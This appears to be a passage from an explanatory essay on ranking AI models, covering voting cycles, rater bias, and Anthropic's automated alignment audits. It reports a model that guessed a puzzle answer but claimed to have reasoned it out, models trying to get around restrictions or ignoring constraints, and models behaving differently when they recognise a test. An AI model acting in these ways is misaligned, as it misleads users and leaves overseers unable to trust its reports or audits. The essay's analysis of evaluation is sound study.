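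Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles, but again makes the order of two models depend on which others are included. On high-school world history, Claude 3 Opus was third of 15 models. Adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all of them, dropped it to fifth, below Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude's rank on time but not GPT-3.5's. Adding one model reversed the order of others in 44 of the 57 subjects.

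Gordienko and colleagues give three conditions, any one of which guarantees a consistent ranking. The first two require an odd number of measures.

- *Single-peaked*: the condition described earlier for answers of different lengths, with measures in place of raters and models in a line, such as from small to large.
- *Group-separable*: any set of models splits into two groups, with each measure putting one whole group above the other. The measures may disagree about which group is on top.
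- *Distance-restricted*: any two measures disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

A ranking can be consistent without meeting any of these conditions. Of 80 data sets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning tasks, only four met one of them, but 40 had a consistent ranking. On another 21, one model beat all the others despite inconsistencies lower down. When no model beats all the others, the researchers recommend reporting the top cycle as a shortlist and choosing from it according to the purpose, for example by taking the most accurate model.

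The voters here are measurements, so these cycle rates don't apply to people. Giving measurements equal votes is also harder to justify than giving people equal votes, because the developer chooses which measurements to include, and adding a second measurement of speed would double its weight. If the measurements were alignment criteria, a policy could win on a slightly warmer tone and fewer needless refusals despite being more willing to help with weapons. Most people would want a minimum standard for refusing to help with weapons, whatever the other scores.

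### Faults that raters cannot see

Even a complete ranking with no cycles can put a less aligned model first. Xing's model of limited attention implies that a win rate near one half can hide a large difference in quality. For example, one answer may confidently state something false that would take an hour to check.

Bias can also produce preferences without cycles. Suppose a careful answer is worth 1 and a misleading one 0, but raters unconsciously add 1.5 for the misleading answer's polished style. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they then prefer the misleading answer 62% of the time. If every answer gets a fixed bonus of this kind, the model fits the votes exactly, however many answers there are, so a test for cycles would not detect the bias.

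More votes help only if raters notice the difference at all. In Xing's model, when there are no such biases, halving raters' attention to a difference quadruples the votes needed to detect it.

Some faults can't be seen in the answer. In one training example that Anthropic published, a version of its Claude Opus 5 model guessed the answer to a visual puzzle because the puzzle looked familiar, but told the user that it had worked out how the faces fold together. A rater who saw only the answer and its explanation could easily have preferred that response to an honest "I'm guessing".

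### What a laboratory's claim rests on

The puzzle example comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which accompanied the model's release in July and described it as "our most aligned model to date on our automated behavioral audit". For each model, Anthropic ran about 3,200 sessions based on about 1,600 scenarios, many involving attempts at misuse or opportunities to misbehave. One AI model played the user and controlled the situation, and another, Claude Mythos 5, rated the behaviour on several dozen scales. Anthropic then compared the models by their average ratings, without using human votes.

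This is closest to a claim about averages. Each model gets a score on the same test, so comparisons within one audit cannot form a cycle, but the result depends on the mix of scenarios. Anthropic acknowledges that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models and hard to interpret on their own. The judge was also one of the models compared. If it favoured its own behaviour, that would have counted against Opus 5, but it might overlook faults that it shares with Opus 5.

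The results don't support the stronger claim that Opus 5 was better on every criterion. It cooperated with misuse less than any other model Anthropic tested and was less reckless. But it ignored explicit constraints slightly more often than Mythos 5 and made slightly more false factual claims than the older Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's internal use, it tried to get around restrictions about as often as Mythos 5, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses.

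Comparisons from different audits can form a cycle if the test changes between releases. Anthropic reduces this risk by running several older models through each new audit. The April audit of Claude Mythos Preview used 2,300 sessions and about 1,150 scenarios, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's method.

The published comparisons include slight regressions but no cycle. In June, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 slightly behind Mythos Preview. In September, it reported that Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour.

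Models that recognise a test may also behave better during it. In an audit of the newer Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity. The readings suggested that in 43% of sessions the model had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without one, a better score could partly reflect a better ability to spot tests.

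Claims about a fixed threshold need separate evidence, because a better-aligned model can be more dangerous. *Section 4a*, a summary of the system card for Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic called the model its best-aligned by a significant margin and also said that it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. A more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. If misbehaviour becomes half as common but ten times as harmful, expected harm is five times as large.

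Anthropic's estimate of overall risk also changed separately from its comparisons. In July, Anthropic rated alignment risk "very low". By late September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low".

The independent evaluator METR reviewed the case for that rating using only Anthropic's internal risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and they gave less weight to alignment training and safeguards.
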